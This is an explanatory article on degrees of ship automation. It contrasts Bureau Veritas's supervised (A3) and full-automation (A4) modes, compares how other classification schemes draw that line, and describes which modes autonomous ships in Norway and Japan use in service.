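# Supervised and Fully Automated Ships: When Humans Are Told What the System Decides

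## How do a supervised ship and a fully automated ship differ?

An autonomous ship is one on which computers do some of the work a crew would otherwise do, including work that calls for judgement, such as deciding when to turn out of another vessel's way. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates international shipping, calls this a maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) defines a MASS as any ship which "to a varying degree, can operate independently of human interaction". IMO adopted the Code for cargo ships in May 2026 and invited governments to give effect to it from 1 July, but it is not yet mandatory.

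A "varying degree" could mean anything from a computer that suggests a course to a ship that crosses an ocean with nobody watching. Classification societies, which set technical standards for ships and certify compliance, have drawn up finer scales. Bureau Veritas, one of these societies, published a five-degree scale in its guidance note NI 641. The top two degrees, supervised and full automation, are easy to confuse. In both, the system decides and acts by itself, and a human can override it. The system informs a human of every decision in supervised mode, but only in an emergency in full-automation mode.

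### Functions and people

Owners automate a ship one function at a time. EMSA's *Framework for Generic Risk Assessment Tool for MASS Concepts* (2020), which the classification society DNV GL (now DNV) wrote for the European Maritime Safety Agency, divides a ship's work into functions such as navigation, manoeuvring, communication, mooring, ballasting, power management, cargo handling and fire protection. DNV GL thought inspection and repair were poorly suited to automation because they consist largely of irregular manual jobs, such as tracing a fault or replacing a part. IMO's MASS Code likewise applies to a single autonomous function even where people on board handle the others.

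The term "supervised ship" is shorthand, because Bureau Veritas assigns a degree of automation to each system rather than to the whole ship. It also allows several degrees during one voyage. A ship might run its ballast pumps in full-automation mode while an officer steers by hand. It might also navigate in full-automation mode in mid-ocean and in supervised mode near the coast.

The people who work with these systems may be on the bridge, elsewhere on board, or in a remote operations centre, a site away from the ship where operators run some or all of its functions. Being elsewhere on board is the least familiar arrangement. *Learning to Swim* describes the B0 | BZERO project, which aims to let a crewed ship's bridge go without a watchkeeper for eight hours at a time. The officers would be a few decks away, eating or asleep. Faivre (2026), in *Updates on the developments of the IMO MASS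 Code*, reports that an IMO working group agreed in 2024 that the master, the person in command, must be on board whenever anyone else is.

### Four stages of a task

Bureau Veritas describes any task, whoever performs it, as a sequence of four stages. The scheme goes back to a model that the psychologists Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, and it fits collision avoidance well:

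1. Acquiring information: sensing and registering what is there. A radar picks up an echo, a camera picks up lights.
2. Analysing it: comparing the data with set limits, following a trend, predicting what comes next. Will the other ship pass clear, and by how much?
3. Deciding: generating options, comparing them and selecting one. The ship could turn, slow down or carry on.
4. Acting: carrying out the choice. The rudder moves.

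Other bodies use nearly the same list. *Requirements for Autonomous and Remote Control Functions* (2024), from the American classification society ABS, lists monitoring, analysis, decision and action, and calls a function autonomous when machines perform all four without human intervention. IMO's MASS Code defines a "control action" as any one of the four. DNV GL pointed out in its report for EMSA, however, that each stage depends on the one before, and that a task may loop through them several times before it is finished.

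The stages show exactly which part of a job a human has handed over. A radar that sounds a warning performs the first stage and part of the second. A system that proposes a new course is at the boundary between the second and third.

### Bureau Veritas's five degrees

Bureau Veritas first released NI 641 at the end of December 2017, and the edition it now lists, Bureau Veritas' *NI641 Guidelines for autonomous shipping* (2019), dates from October 2019. DNV GL set out the definitions of that edition for EMSA, degree by degree. In condensed form they are:

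| Degree | What the system does | What the human does | What the system tells the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0, human operated | Acquires information | Makes all decisions and controls all functions, from on board | The information it has acquired |
| A1, human directed | Acquires and analyses information, suggests actions | Decides and acts | Its suggestions |
| A2, human delegated | Also takes decisions and initiates actions, but waits for confirmation | Confirms or rejects | The decision it wants confirmed |
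| A3, human supervised (supervised mode) | Performs all four stages without waiting for confirmation | Supervises, and can always take control | Every decision and action |
| A4, full automation (full-automation mode) | Performs all four stages, under defined conditions | Need not supervise, but can always take control | Nothing, except in an emergency |

Each step from A0 to A3 moves some work from the human to the system, but the step from A3 to A4 moves none because the system already acquires and analyses information, decides and acts at A3. In both degrees the human may be on board or ashore. At A4 the system stops reporting its decisions to the human, and nobody needs to supervise it. A4 also differs in that Bureau Veritas grants it only "at defined conditions and in specific circumstances", so full-automation mode always has a boundary, perhaps a stretch of water or a limit on wind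 and waves.

The distinction between supervised (A3) and fully automated (A4) ships fits a little awkwardly with how Bureau Veritas explains its own scale. Its *Different Degrees of Automation* (2024) defines the degree of automation as the amount of decision-making authority that the human defers to the system. By that measure A3 and A4 look the same, because the system needs nobody's permission in either. The best defence of the distinction is probably that a supervisor who is told of the system's decisions keeps more authority, because they can reverse a bad one. On a fully automated ship the human formally has the same right, but can't use it on decisions they never hear about.

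The difference also affects which errors go uncaught. The International Institute of Marine Surveying (IIMS, 2024) summarised Bureau Veritas's view that human error matters most at low degrees of automation and system error at high ones. At A3, the system's reports give a person at least a chance to catch a system error before it does harm. At A4, that chance depends on the system detecting a problem or on somebody happening to look.

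### Does the supervised system wait for a yes?

*Autonomous Shipping and Cybersecurity* (Pancorbo Crespo, Guerrero Gómez and González Arias, 2019), by three engineers at Bureau Veritas, describes A3 differently. In its table of the same five levels, the supervised system "awaits confirmation" while humans are always informed of decisions and actions. At the level below, humans must confirm decisions. If both entries were right, levels 2 and 3 would be almost the same, and the system would not act by itself in supervised mode.

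The October 2019 edition of the guidance note contradicts the table. In the wording that EMSA reproduces, the system at A3 invokes functions "without expecting human confirmation"; it requests confirmation at A2. DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping* likewise says that a system under supervised autonomy can decide and act without waiting for human acknowledgement.

The source of the table's wording is less clear. The article appeared in July 2019, three months before the revision, and cites the 2017 edition. Bureau Veritas may have changed the definition between editions, or the engineers may have made a mistake. A typing error seems unlikely, because in the next row the fully autonomous system "does NOT await confirmation" (capitals in the original), which suggests that confirmation was meant to separate the top two levels. Either way, the later text is the one to use, and under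 it a supervised system does not wait for confirmation.

The table differs from the 2019 edition in two more ways. It groups levels 2, 3 and 4 as "autonomous", a word the guidance note uses only for the highest degree. It also marks the top level as uncrewed, while the guidance note allows a crew at every degree.

### Who is present, and where

Whether a ship has a crew is separate from how much its systems decide, so Bureau Veritas uses a second scale, the degree of control. *Different Degrees of Control* (Bureau Veritas, 2024) describes this as the gradual transfer of control from workstations on board to the remote operations centre. Direct control, by people on board, is graded from DC0 to DC3, and remote control from RC0 to RC3. The grade depends on whether the people in either location are, for example, actively monitoring or only available to respond to an alarm.

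Bureau Veritas' *Smartship* (2022) shows the two scales at work in the society's rules for uncrewed vessels of less than 500 gross tonnage. The rules admit three combinations:

- A1-DC0-RC3: the system suggests, nobody is on board, and a remote operator has full control.
- A2-DC0-RC2: the system decides subject to confirmation, nobody is on board, and remote control is discontinuous.
- A3-DC0-RC1: the system acts under supervision, nobody is on board, and remote control is available.

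The person ashore does less as the system takes on more. These rules have no fourth line for A4, so a small uncrewed vessel has no way to operate in full-automation mode under them.

The two scales match for this one class of vessel, but they can differ for others. A vessel with nobody aboard may automate hardly any decisions, because a person ashore is steering it. The Belgian company Seafar has fitted its communication system to more than 40 ships, and Bureau Veritas approved the system in principle to support RC3, full remote control. RC3 describes what the operator ashore does, not how many decisions the ship's own computers make.

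The opposite case is a fully crewed ship whose navigation system runs at A4. A dozen people may be on board, but none are on the bridge, and nobody is told about a course change unless there is an emergency. Bureau Veritas' *Are we ready for autonomous ships?* makes the general point that an autonomous ship is not necessarily unmanned. Neither a passenger on a nearby ferry nor an officer on the bridge of another vessel could tell by looking which mode the ship was in.

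### Two ships meet at night

Suppose a cargo ship's autonomous navigation system is in charge on a clear night, and another ship is coming straight towards it. Each ship is travelling at 12 knots (nautical miles an hour), so the gap between them closes at 24 knots, or 0.4 nautical miles a minute. The international collision regulations require ships meeting head-on to turn to starboard, so that they pass port side to port side. According to Faivre, an IMO working group agreed in 2023 that these regulations need no amendment and can apply in full to any maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS).

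Suppose, for illustration, that the radar detects the other ship at 10 nautical miles, the system identifies a head-on meeting at 6, and it turns its own ship 30 degrees to starboard at 4. If the other ship holds its course, the two pass about one nautical mile apart, ten minutes after the turn. If the other ship makes the same turn, as it should, they pass about two miles apart.

| Time | What the system does | Message in supervised mode | Message in full-automation mode |
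|---|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes before the ships would meet | Detects a ship ahead | None required | None |
| 15 minutes before | Works out from lights, radar and radio data that the ships are meeting head-on | None required | None |
| 10 minutes before | Decides to turn 30 degrees to starboard | 1. The decision to turn | None |
| Seconds later | Moves the rudder and sounds one short blast on the whistle | 2. The turn and the whistle signal | None |
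| When the other ship is past and clear | Decides to resume the old course | 3. The decision to turn back | None |
| Seconds later | Steers back | 4. The turn back | None |

The two ships follow identical tracks, but the human receives four messages in supervised mode and none in full-automation mode. The first two rows are blank even in supervised mode because, under Bureau Veritas's definition, the system informs the human of "decisions and actions", which are stages three and four. A considerate designer would probably have the system announce the head-on meeting as soon as it recognised it, five minutes before the turn, but the definition does not require this.

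The total of four is also somewhat arbitrary, because it depends on what qualifies as a decision. A navigation system may recalculate its course every second and choose each time to keep it. If each of those choices is a decision, a literal reading of A3 would require sending the supervisor hundreds of messages before the rudder moved. Otherwise, the designer has to settle which choices are big enough to report, and two ships at the same degree could differ a good deal in what they tell their supervisors.

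The definitions also leave open when the human must be told. Under DNV's definition, the operator learns the system's intentions in real time, which suggests notice before the system acts. Bureau Veritas requires only that the human be informed, so a message that arrives after the rudder has turned still satisfies A3, even though the supervisor can then only correct the ship's turn, not prevent it.

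At A2, one degree of autonomy lower, the first message would have been a request for confirmation. Until somebody answered, the ship would have held its course, closing the distance to the other ship by 0.4 nautical miles every minute. After five minutes without an answer, that distance would have fallen from four miles to two, and the same 30-degree turn would have cleared the other ship by only half a mile if that ship held its course. At A3, the ship turns on time even if the human doesn't respond. The "awaits confirmation" entry in the engineers' table therefore makes a practical difference when the supervisor is away.

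Suppose the other ship wrongly turns to port with two miles left, crossing the first ship's path. In supervised mode, the human has already had two messages and now gets more as the system decides on a harder turn or an emergency stop. In full-automation mode, the human may get a first message only now, about five minutes before a possible collision, without having known there was another ship. Even that message depends on whether the designers classed such a situation as an emergency.

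### Reported, available and recorded information

Where the table lists "None", someone may still have been able to find out what the system was doing. Information about what a system is doing can reach people in three ways. The system sends reported information without anyone asking for it. Available information sits on a display or behind a menu, where a person has to look for it. Recorded information goes into a log that people normally read afterwards, if at all.

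In supervised mode, the system reports the four decisions and actions. The radar echo, the predicted passing distance and the options the system rejected, such as slowing down, would typically be available on a screen, if the designers had built one to show them. The system would log the raw sensor data.

Full-automation mode takes the four messages out of the first group, and Bureau Veritas's definition does not settle which of the other groups they fall into. Bureau Veritas expressly allows supervision at A4, from on board or ashore, but says the system does not need it. A remote operator watching a live chart will see the ship turn to starboard and can ask why, even though she has received no message. An officer asleep in a cabin can learn of the same turn only from the log in the morning. An A4 ship with someone watching can therefore have, for the moment, a better-informed human than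 some supervised ships do.

The drafting of the MASS Code shows that logging has a different purpose from supervision. IMO's *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026), submitted shortly before the Code was adopted, cites draft wording under which a ship with no crew would automatically store records of its navigational activities, both on board and at the remote operations centre. Another draft clause covers the times at which a navigation system ran in a degraded state or carried out a fallback response, meaning the steps that take a ship into a predefined safe condition when it can no longer operate within its limits. The intended readers include the ship's flag state authorities and marine investigators, who would learn the full details of the turn to starboard days or months after it happened.

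The mode also changes what a person can conclude from hearing nothing. A supervisor who has had no message for four hours can infer that either the system has made no reportable decision or the message link is broken, and can check the link. On a ship in full-automation mode, four hours without a message could mean that the sea was empty, that the system made a dozen well-judged turns, or that it is failing to recognise an emergency. The officer can find out which only by checking the display or the log.

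## How do other classification schemes draw the line?

Bureau Veritas separates supervised mode from full-automation mode by what the system reports to a human. This idea is much older than autonomous ships, and other bodies have used it in several of their scales for shipping. Those scales don't all draw the line in the same place, and others measure something else.

### Ten levels from 1978

Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviewed how people control underwater vehicles from a distance. According to *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), Sheridan and Verplank thought nobody yet had the devices or the understanding to build an underwater vehicle that could work alone. They instead looked for arrangements that would bring some of the benefits of autonomy, and listed ten ways for a person and a computer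 to share a decision.

The ship researcher Ørnulf Jan Rødseth reprinted the ten levels in his paper for Lee and Rødseth's *Proceedings of the 1st International Conference on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2018). At level 1 the human does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out. At levels 2 to 4 the computer works out options, then suggests one, then selects one, but the human remains free to ignore it. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, which is Bureau Veritas's A2 under another name. From there on the computer needs no approval:

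- Level 6: the computer selects an action and informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it".
- Level 7: it does the whole job and "necessarily tells human what it did".
- Level 8: it does the whole job and tells the human only if the human asks.
- Level 9: it does the whole job and "decides what the human should be told".
- Level 10: it also decides whether to do the job at all, and tells the human if it sees fit.

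The computer does the same work at levels 7, 8 and 9. The levels differ only in what determines the information the human receives: a fixed rule at level 7, the human's choice at level 8, and the computer's choice at level 9.

Supervised mode matches level 6 if the messages arrive early enough for the human to stop the ship's turn and level 7 if they arrive afterwards. Bureau Veritas's definition permits either. Full-automation mode comes closest to level 9 but gives the computer less discretion, because the designers decide in advance that the human must be told about emergencies and the computer only judges whether one has begun. If the officer can also look up past decisions on a display, the ship offers level 8 as well.

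Sheridan co-wrote the 2000 paper behind Bureau Veritas's four stages, which included a condensed and slightly changed version of the ten levels. In this later version, which Johnson and colleagues reproduce, the human at level 6 has a "restricted time to veto" instead of plenty of time, and the computer at level 10 ignores the human.

The original scale ran to three pages, with arrows between what the human does and what the computer does. It treated telling the human as a separate function from selecting an action and starting it. It had no function for stopping the computer, although level 6 makes sense only if the human can stop it. The ship scales mostly fill this gap by giving the human an override.

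### What the ship scales measure

DNV's scheme is the closest to Bureau Veritas's. Maritime Professional's *DNV Class Notations for Safer Autonomous Shipping* (2025) describes the Autonomous and Remotely Operated Ships (AROS) notations, labels that DNV has offered since 1 January 2025 to show what a ship can do. The notations cover four modes: remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy and full autonomy. Under supervised autonomy, the system notifies the operator of its planned actions in real time, and the operator can override them. DNV says this happens only in exceptional circumstances under full autonomy, which could mean that the system rarely notifies the operator, or only that the operator rarely intervenes.

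DNV's older scale supports the second reading. The 2018 guideline, which EMSA's report reproduces, distinguished a "self-controlled" function, which a human could override, from an "autonomous" one, in which a human normally could not intervene. If full autonomy under AROS keeps that meaning, it gives the human less power to intervene than Bureau Veritas's A4, where a person can always take control.

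The Indian Register of Shipping (IRClass), another classification society, draws the line according to whether the operator has time to object. MarineLink's *IRClass Publishes Guidelines for Autonomous and Remotely Operated Vessels* (2021) lists five levels. At level 3 the system acts when the operator permits it. At level 4 it starts a control action by itself but waits for a predetermined time before executing it, and at level 5 it selects and executes actions without that wait. The wait at level 4 is useful only if the operator knows that an action is pending, so the system presumably has to inform the operator, although this isn't in the definition. IRClass would presumably put Bureau Veritas's supervised system at level 5, together with systems that inform nobody, because it may inform the operator and turn the ship in the same second.

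The Central Commission for the Navigation of the Rhine (CCNR) has a scale for river vessels that does not consider whether humans are told what the system decides. Its *International definition of levels of automation in inland navigation* (2022) sets out levels 0 to 5. From level 3 upwards, the system performs all navigation tasks in a given context, including collision avoidance. At level 3, the boatmaster must be receptive to requests to intervene and to system failures, and respond appropriately. At level 4, the system also handles the fallback, and the boatmaster is not expected to respond. Level 5 is the same, but without restriction to particular waters or conditions.

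Levels 3 and 4 differ in what must happen when a barge meets conditions it can't handle, such as fog too thick for its sensors. At level 3 the barge depends on somebody answering its call for help, while at level 4 it must be able to reach safety unaided. How much the system reported to the boatmaster beforehand doesn't affect the level. A system that reports every decision but can cope without an answer is therefore at level 4, and one that reports nothing until it needs help is at level 3. Bureau Veritas would rank these two systems in the opposite order.

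The industry group One Sea proposed six levels on a similar principle. According to The Motorship's *Whitepaper proposes MASS levels of autonomy*, the group wanted to grade ships by their need for human attention or attendance and to keep crew numbers out of the definition. Lloyd's List's *One Sea unveils a human-centric grading of automation* presented the proposal as a response to confusion over what counts as autonomous operation. Rødseth's five degrees, DA0 to DA4, also depend on whether somebody needs to be at the controls. At DA3, an operator must return to the controls within a maximum time after an alert, while DA4 never requires anyone to return. He assigned Sheridan's levels 7 to 10 to DA4 because none of them needs a human, so his scheme doesn't distinguish between systems that tell the human everything and those that tell the human nothing.

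The main definitions in ISO/TS 23860, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) vocabulary for autonomous ships, distinguish "automatic" from "autonomous" processes instead of ranking levels of autonomy. Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023) explain the difference in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*. An automatic process can run without human control under specified conditions. An autonomous process has also been designed and verified to run without human assistance under certain conditions. The vocabulary classifies human involvement separately, using four operator control modes: monitoring, strategic control, tactical control and direct control. Monitoring can accompany autonomous operation, so a supervised ship may be just as autonomous in ISO's sense as one that nobody is monitoring.

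Lloyd's Register, the British classification society, has changed its scale more than once. MarineLink's *LR Defines 'Autonomy Levels' for Ship Design and Operation* (2016) listed levels AL1 to AL6, where AL6 was a fully autonomous ship that requires no access during a mission. The society's February 2017 code for unmanned vessels had seven levels, AL0 to AL6. According to EMSA, these levels describe where the operator is, how closely the operator supervises, and whether the operator has an opportunity to intervene and override.

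Ten months later, Lloyd's Register revised its 2016 procedure. Maritime London's *Revised update of Lloyd's Register's Cyber-enabled ships ShipRight procedure launched* (2017) reports that the autonomy levels were renamed "accessibility levels" and that the highest, AL5, needs no permission from on board and allows no override. Lloyd's Register's *Digital Ships Procedures* now lists a version from January 2019 and notes that Lloyd's Register is updating it.

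The IMO sorted ships largely by where the people are. It devised four degrees of autonomy for its regulatory scoping exercise, a review of how existing rules would apply to autonomous ships. *Autonomous ships successfully navigating through the shallows*, by the law firm HFW, describes the first as most likely a conventional ship, operated by seafarers on board with some automated processes and decision support. The second is a remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board, and the third is one without them. The fourth is a fully autonomous ship, whose operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself. There is no separate degree for supervised mode.

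| What the scheme measures | Scheme | Supervised side of the line | Full-autonomy side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the human is informed | Sheridan and Verplank | Levels 6 and 7: always, before or after the action | Level 9: when the computer decides |
| Whether the human is informed | DNV's AROS notations | Supervised autonomy: intentions in real time | Full autonomy: only in exceptional circumstances, on one reading |
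| Whether the human has time to object | IRClass | Level 4: the system waits for a set time | Level 5: no set wait |
| Whether the human must respond | CCNR | Level 3: must respond to a request | Level 4: nobody expects a response |
| Whether the human must respond | One Sea | Greater need for attention or attendance | Less need, or none |
| Whether the process needs human assistance | ISO/TS 23860 | No separate class; monitoring is optional | No separate class |
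| How far a human supervises and can override | Lloyd's Register, AL0 to AL6 (February 2017) | Lower levels: closer supervision | AL6: fully autonomous |
| Whether people on board can override | Lloyd's Register, accessibility levels (December 2017) | Below AL5 | AL5: no override |
| Where the human is | IMO's scoping exercise | No separate class | Degree four |

### One ship on several scales

The cargo ship that met another vessel at night might have a navigation system that can handle ordinary traffic but needs a person to respond in some emergencies. The same software could be used in three ways. In the first, an officer stands on the bridge and receives every decision. In the second, the officer sleeps in a cabin, and the system wakes her only in an emergency. In the third, the ship sails with nobody aboard, and the system calls an operator ashore only in an emergency.

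| Scheme | Officer on the bridge, told everything | Officer asleep, called in an emergency | Nobody aboard, operator ashore called in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau Veritas | A3 | A4 | A4 |
| Sheridan and Verplank | 6 or 7 | 9 | 9 |
| DNV's AROS notations | Supervised autonomy, onboard | Full autonomy, onboard | Full autonomy, off-ship |
| IRClass | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| CCNR | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| IMO's scoping exercise | One | One | Three or four |

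These placements follow from the definitions; no classification society has assessed such a ship, and CCNR's levels are meant for inland craft. When the officer goes to bed, the ship's level changes on the first three scales but not on the others. Its IMO degree stays the same until the crew leaves, and then depends on whether an operator who waits for a call counts as controlling the ship remotely.

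If the ship gains a dependable fallback, so that it can keep itself safe even if nobody answers, it rises from 3 to 4 on CCNR's scale. None of the other entries has to change, although this may be the most important improvement for the officer asleep in her cabin.

Level numbers are also easy to misread because their meanings vary between schemes. An owner who asks a shipyard for "level 4" gets a system that pauses for objections if the yard uses IRClass's guidelines, but one that needs no human response if it uses the Rhine definitions. Meanings can also change within one organization. Lloyd's Register made AL5 the second-highest level in its February 2017 code and the highest in its procedure that December. The ship with the officer in her cabin wouldn't qualify for the later AL5, because she can override the system, but it would reach the top of Bureau Veritas's scale.

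### Are levels worth having?

Rødseth cites a survey of 14 such schemes and thinks it unlikely that one common scale could serve even a single type of vehicle, because people write scales for different purposes. IMO wanted to test its existing rules, while classification societies want to set requirements for equipment. These different purposes would explain the disagreements in the table. Some critics, however, think the problem is the idea of a scale itself.

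Rødseth and Wennersberg make their case with an ordinary autopilot, which holds a ship on course. On open water, with no chance of a collision for a sufficient time ahead, they call the autopilot autonomous because the operator can leave it alone. Among obstacles they call it automatic, because somebody has to keep checking that it is still safe. If it is connected to a radar that warns the operator early enough, it is autonomous among the same obstacles. The autopilot does the same thing in all three cases, so a level assigned to the equipment would not reflect the difference.

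They conclude that a given function is either autonomous or not under given conditions. Fire protection may need to be autonomous for a whole voyage, while navigation is autonomous only where the collision-avoidance system can detect trouble in time. On their account, a ship that needs its supervisor's continuous attention is not autonomous, however many decisions the computer makes.

The 1978 list was meant for single decisions rather than whole voyages. Johnson and colleagues point out that its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", and that later researchers stretched it to cover teams of people and machines doing complex work. They also doubt that the levels form a true order. A computer that only supplies options seems to have less autonomy than one that picks among them, but it may have more power if it filters the options and the human can't see what it left out. It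 is also unclear whether starting an action should rank above telling somebody about it. They suggest that this depends on how critical the action and the message are. At sea, a message about a turn towards another ship could easily matter more than the authority to run a ballast pump.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) objects to ranking systems on a single scale. He treats the level of automation and the level of human control as two dimensions, and thinks designers should aim for a high level of both. His framework suits the step from A3 to A4 better than Bureau Veritas's single scale, which makes the step look like an advance in automation. Under his framework, the level of automation stays the same and human control falls, because the human is told less.

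Sheridan answers some of this in *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explaining that he and Verplank proposed the levels to counter a popular notion that systems were either automated or not. Critics complained that the paper gave no guidance on using the levels in design, but it was never meant to. The all-or-nothing notion sounds much like Rødseth and Wennersberg's conclusion. Theirs is harder to dismiss because they apply it to one function and one set of conditions at a time, so a ship can be autonomous in some respects and not in others.

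EMSA's report contrasts the views of the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley with those of Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning. Endsley argued in 2017 that levels of automation help people explain the range of choices to those with a stake in a system, help researchers study how automation affects human performance, and guide design. Jamieson and Skraaning responded to the general approach that same year, arguing that levels ignore the complexity of real operating environments, so predictions based on them are imprecise and unreliable. Both sides agreed that the concept needed to be made more practical.

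The case for communication is easier to support. Vogler, Sames and colleagues, who work at DNV, report that without a shared framework, developers had each design approved case by case, safety expectations were interpreted inconsistently, and the engineering overhead was considerable. Because AROS is their employer's product, their account is better evidence that the industry needed common terms than that AROS supplies them.

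Levels also appear in contracts. *AUTOSHIPMAN 2024 and Certification for Autonomous Vessel in the UK*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, explains that AUTOSHIPMAN 2024, a standard agreement for managing remotely operated and autonomous ships, defines degrees 1 to 4 consistently with IMO's. The parties can use these degrees to record what sort of ship the contract covers. The degrees don't specify whether the manager's staff will hear about each decision, so parties who care about that need to write a separate clause.

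Rødseth and Wennersberg had themselves proposed levels a year before criticising them, in *Levels of autonomy for ships* (2022), written with their colleague Håvard Nordahl. The paper sets the degree of automation against the degree of human control in a matrix, much as Shneiderman would want. It then converts the matrix into levels, based on how owners would probably organise crews on board and ashore, because the three thought levels more useful in practice.

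DNV's notation is a reasonable compromise. *AROS Class Notations* gives the example of a ship with AROS-NAV(DS,SA,HC) and AROS-ENG(RC,HC). Its navigation system offers decision support (DS) on parts of the voyage and supervised autonomy (SA) on others, while people operate the machinery by remote control (RC). Hybrid control (HC) means people can run these functions from on board or from elsewhere. This answers much of the objection about functions and separates the operator's location from the mode. The notation doesn't show where on the voyage decision support ends and supervised autonomy begins, so the crew still needs a description of the conditions for each.

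In its work for EMSA, DNV GL used no levels at all. Its method lists each action, names the person or system that performs it, and states whether anyone else supports or supervises. In one example, an automated navigation system calculates the arrival time, and a remote operator supports it by loading the port's traffic regulations. Such a list shows a designer exactly who does what, which a single number would not, but it would need a great many rows to cover a whole ship. It would also need another column to show which of the system's decisions the supervisor hears about, and how long before the ship acts on them.

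## Which mode do autonomous ships in service use?

Most autonomous ships whose arrangements are publicly known navigate in something close to supervised mode, with people on board who watch the system and can take over. Others have nobody aboard and are controlled by a person ashore, which is neither mode because that person makes the decisions. None of the commercial ships below is known to navigate in full-automation mode in ordinary service. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice president at ABS, describes a similar pattern across the industry, with a shift from early ideas of fully unmanned ships towards supervised, autonomous and remotely supported ones.

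Some of these ships can do more than the authorities let them do, and press reports tend to describe what they can do.

| Ships | On board | Ashore | Mode of navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yara Birkeland, Marit and Therese (Norway) | Bridge teams | One chief engineer for all three | Probably supervised, when the system navigates |
| Olympia Dream Seto, Genbu, Hokuren Maru No. 2 and Mikage (Japan) | Crews | Centres that can support several ships at once | Supervised, with human lookouts |
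| Reach Remote 1 (Norway) | Nobody | Remote navigators | Neither: remote control |
| Ocean Infinity's surveillance boats (Middle East) | Nobody | A small team for several boats | No verdict |
| Zhi Fei (China) | Unclear | Unclear | No verdict |

### Norway's three electric ships

The Yara Birkeland is an electric container ship that carries fertiliser 11 nautical miles from a factory at Porsgrunn to the port of Brevik in about an hour. Its owner, the fertiliser company Yara, describes a voyage in March 2023 as both fully autonomous and under human supervision. Yara kept three people on board to supervise the ship, citing regulatory issues. Kongsberg, the Norwegian technology group behind the ship's systems, says the crew started at five and would fall from three to two when the technician moved ashore.

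A self-navigating ship supervised by its crew fits Bureau Veritas's A3. It is harder to confirm whether the system also informs the crew of every decision, because the published descriptions cover the crew's duties but not the system's messages.

The people ashore work for Massterly, a joint venture of Kongsberg Maritime and the shipping group Wilhelmsen. Its remote operations centre in Horten also looks after Marit and Therese, two electric cargo ships that cross the Oslofjord for the grocery company ASKO. Kongsberg says the centre can take over and steer a ship remotely if necessary.

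Massterly has the clearest published ratios of ships to people. According to WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*, it received approval for shore-based operation of one vessel in July 2025 and two vessels per operator that October. A trial with three began in February 2026. Progress was slower than planned. In 2024, Kongsberg expected full approval by the end of that year.

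These ratios are weak evidence of how many ships one person could keep from colliding, because the person ashore is doing a chief engineer's job, not a navigator's. Kongsberg Maritime's Pål André Eriksen said that a chief engineer already spends much of the time monitoring automated systems. *Shepherding the Fleet* (2026), an abstract for a talk at the Advanced Maritime Technology Conference, likewise presents the project as a way to keep engineering expertise connected to a ship from shore. On the first three-ship shift, the technician Kenneth Vestly could see alarms, camera feeds and drawings for each ship and talk to the bridge teams on board. He thought the shift worked because of his conversations with the crews.

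In June 2026, the Norwegian research institute SINTEF reported in *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land* that Marit still had two people on board, who could take control, while the ship awaited final approval to sail without a crew. The companies next wanted permission to move the navigator ashore, and then the captain.

In late May 2026, SINTEF and Kongsberg Maritime managed several vessels as one fleet in an exercise in the Oslofjord. Under their scheme, the crew ashore normally see only the most critical information about each ship. If a ship runs into difficulty, the system alerts them and their screens switch to a full overview of it. If several ships have trouble at once, another shore crew takes over responsibility, so a second crew must be available.

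This is closer to full-automation mode than anything the three ships are known to do in service. How close depends on what counts as critical. The operator still learns what the ship decides if the reduced screen shows every change of course, but not if it shows only one green light per ship. WorkBoat365 reports that Massterly is working on low-attention "traffic light" displays.

An undated presentation by Massterly describes a more cautious division of labour. The autonomous system acts as lookout and helmsman, an operator ashore acts as officer of the watch, and a supervisor acts as master. On an ordinary bridge, the lookout reports what is around the ship and the helmsman steers as instructed, so neither decides where the ship goes. Taken literally, this plan would leave navigation decisions with the operator and put the ship below supervised mode.

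### Japan's four certified ships

Japan's MEGURI2040 programme, funded mostly by the charitable Nippon Foundation, has put four ships with autonomous navigation systems into commercial service. The first, the Olympia Dream Seto, carries up to 500 passengers between Okayama and the island of Shodoshima (The Nippon Foundation, *World’s 1st Automated Passenger Ferry (MASS) Enters Commercial Service*, 2025). The container ship Genbu followed in January 2026. By the end of March, the cargo ship Hokuren Maru No. 2 and the small container ship Mikage had also passed government inspection (The Nippon Foundation, *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels*, 2026).

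The Nippon Foundation puts all four at "Level 4", a grade it borrowed from the car industry. Its *World's 1st Automated Coastal Container Vessel (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2026) defines Level 4 as fully automated operation without human intervention, in a designated area and under certain conditions.

Japan's transport ministry, MLIT, was more guarded when it announced the ferry's certificate. It noted in *我が国で初めて「自動運航船」の船舶検査に合格！* (2025) that, for now, seafarers are always on board. They handle the radio and watch for other ships' lights and shapes (objects hoisted by day to show, for example, that a ship is at anchor).

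In MLIT's *実証運航船４隻の比較*, an earlier comparison of the four ships from before Genbu was finished, people identify lights, shapes, sound signals and radio calls, including distress calls, on all four. On the ferry, people also do the job that cameras do on the other three, and the system carries out its route plans under human supervision. Most autonomous navigation systems, not only those in Japan, can't yet evaluate sound signals or radio calls, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026).

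Strictly, then, the four ships fall a little short of A3, because people still acquire some of the information. In other respects Japan's safety standard describes supervised mode almost exactly. MLIT's *自動運航船の安全基準・検査方法* (2025) sets these requirements:

- The system must be able to act without the crew's explicit approval at each step, which rules out A2. A design that treats the crew's silence as approval still qualifies.
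- It must display every avoidance plan, with the reasons for it, where the crew can see it.
- It must notify the crew when the ship has to leave its planned route.
- The crew must be able to override it whenever they choose.

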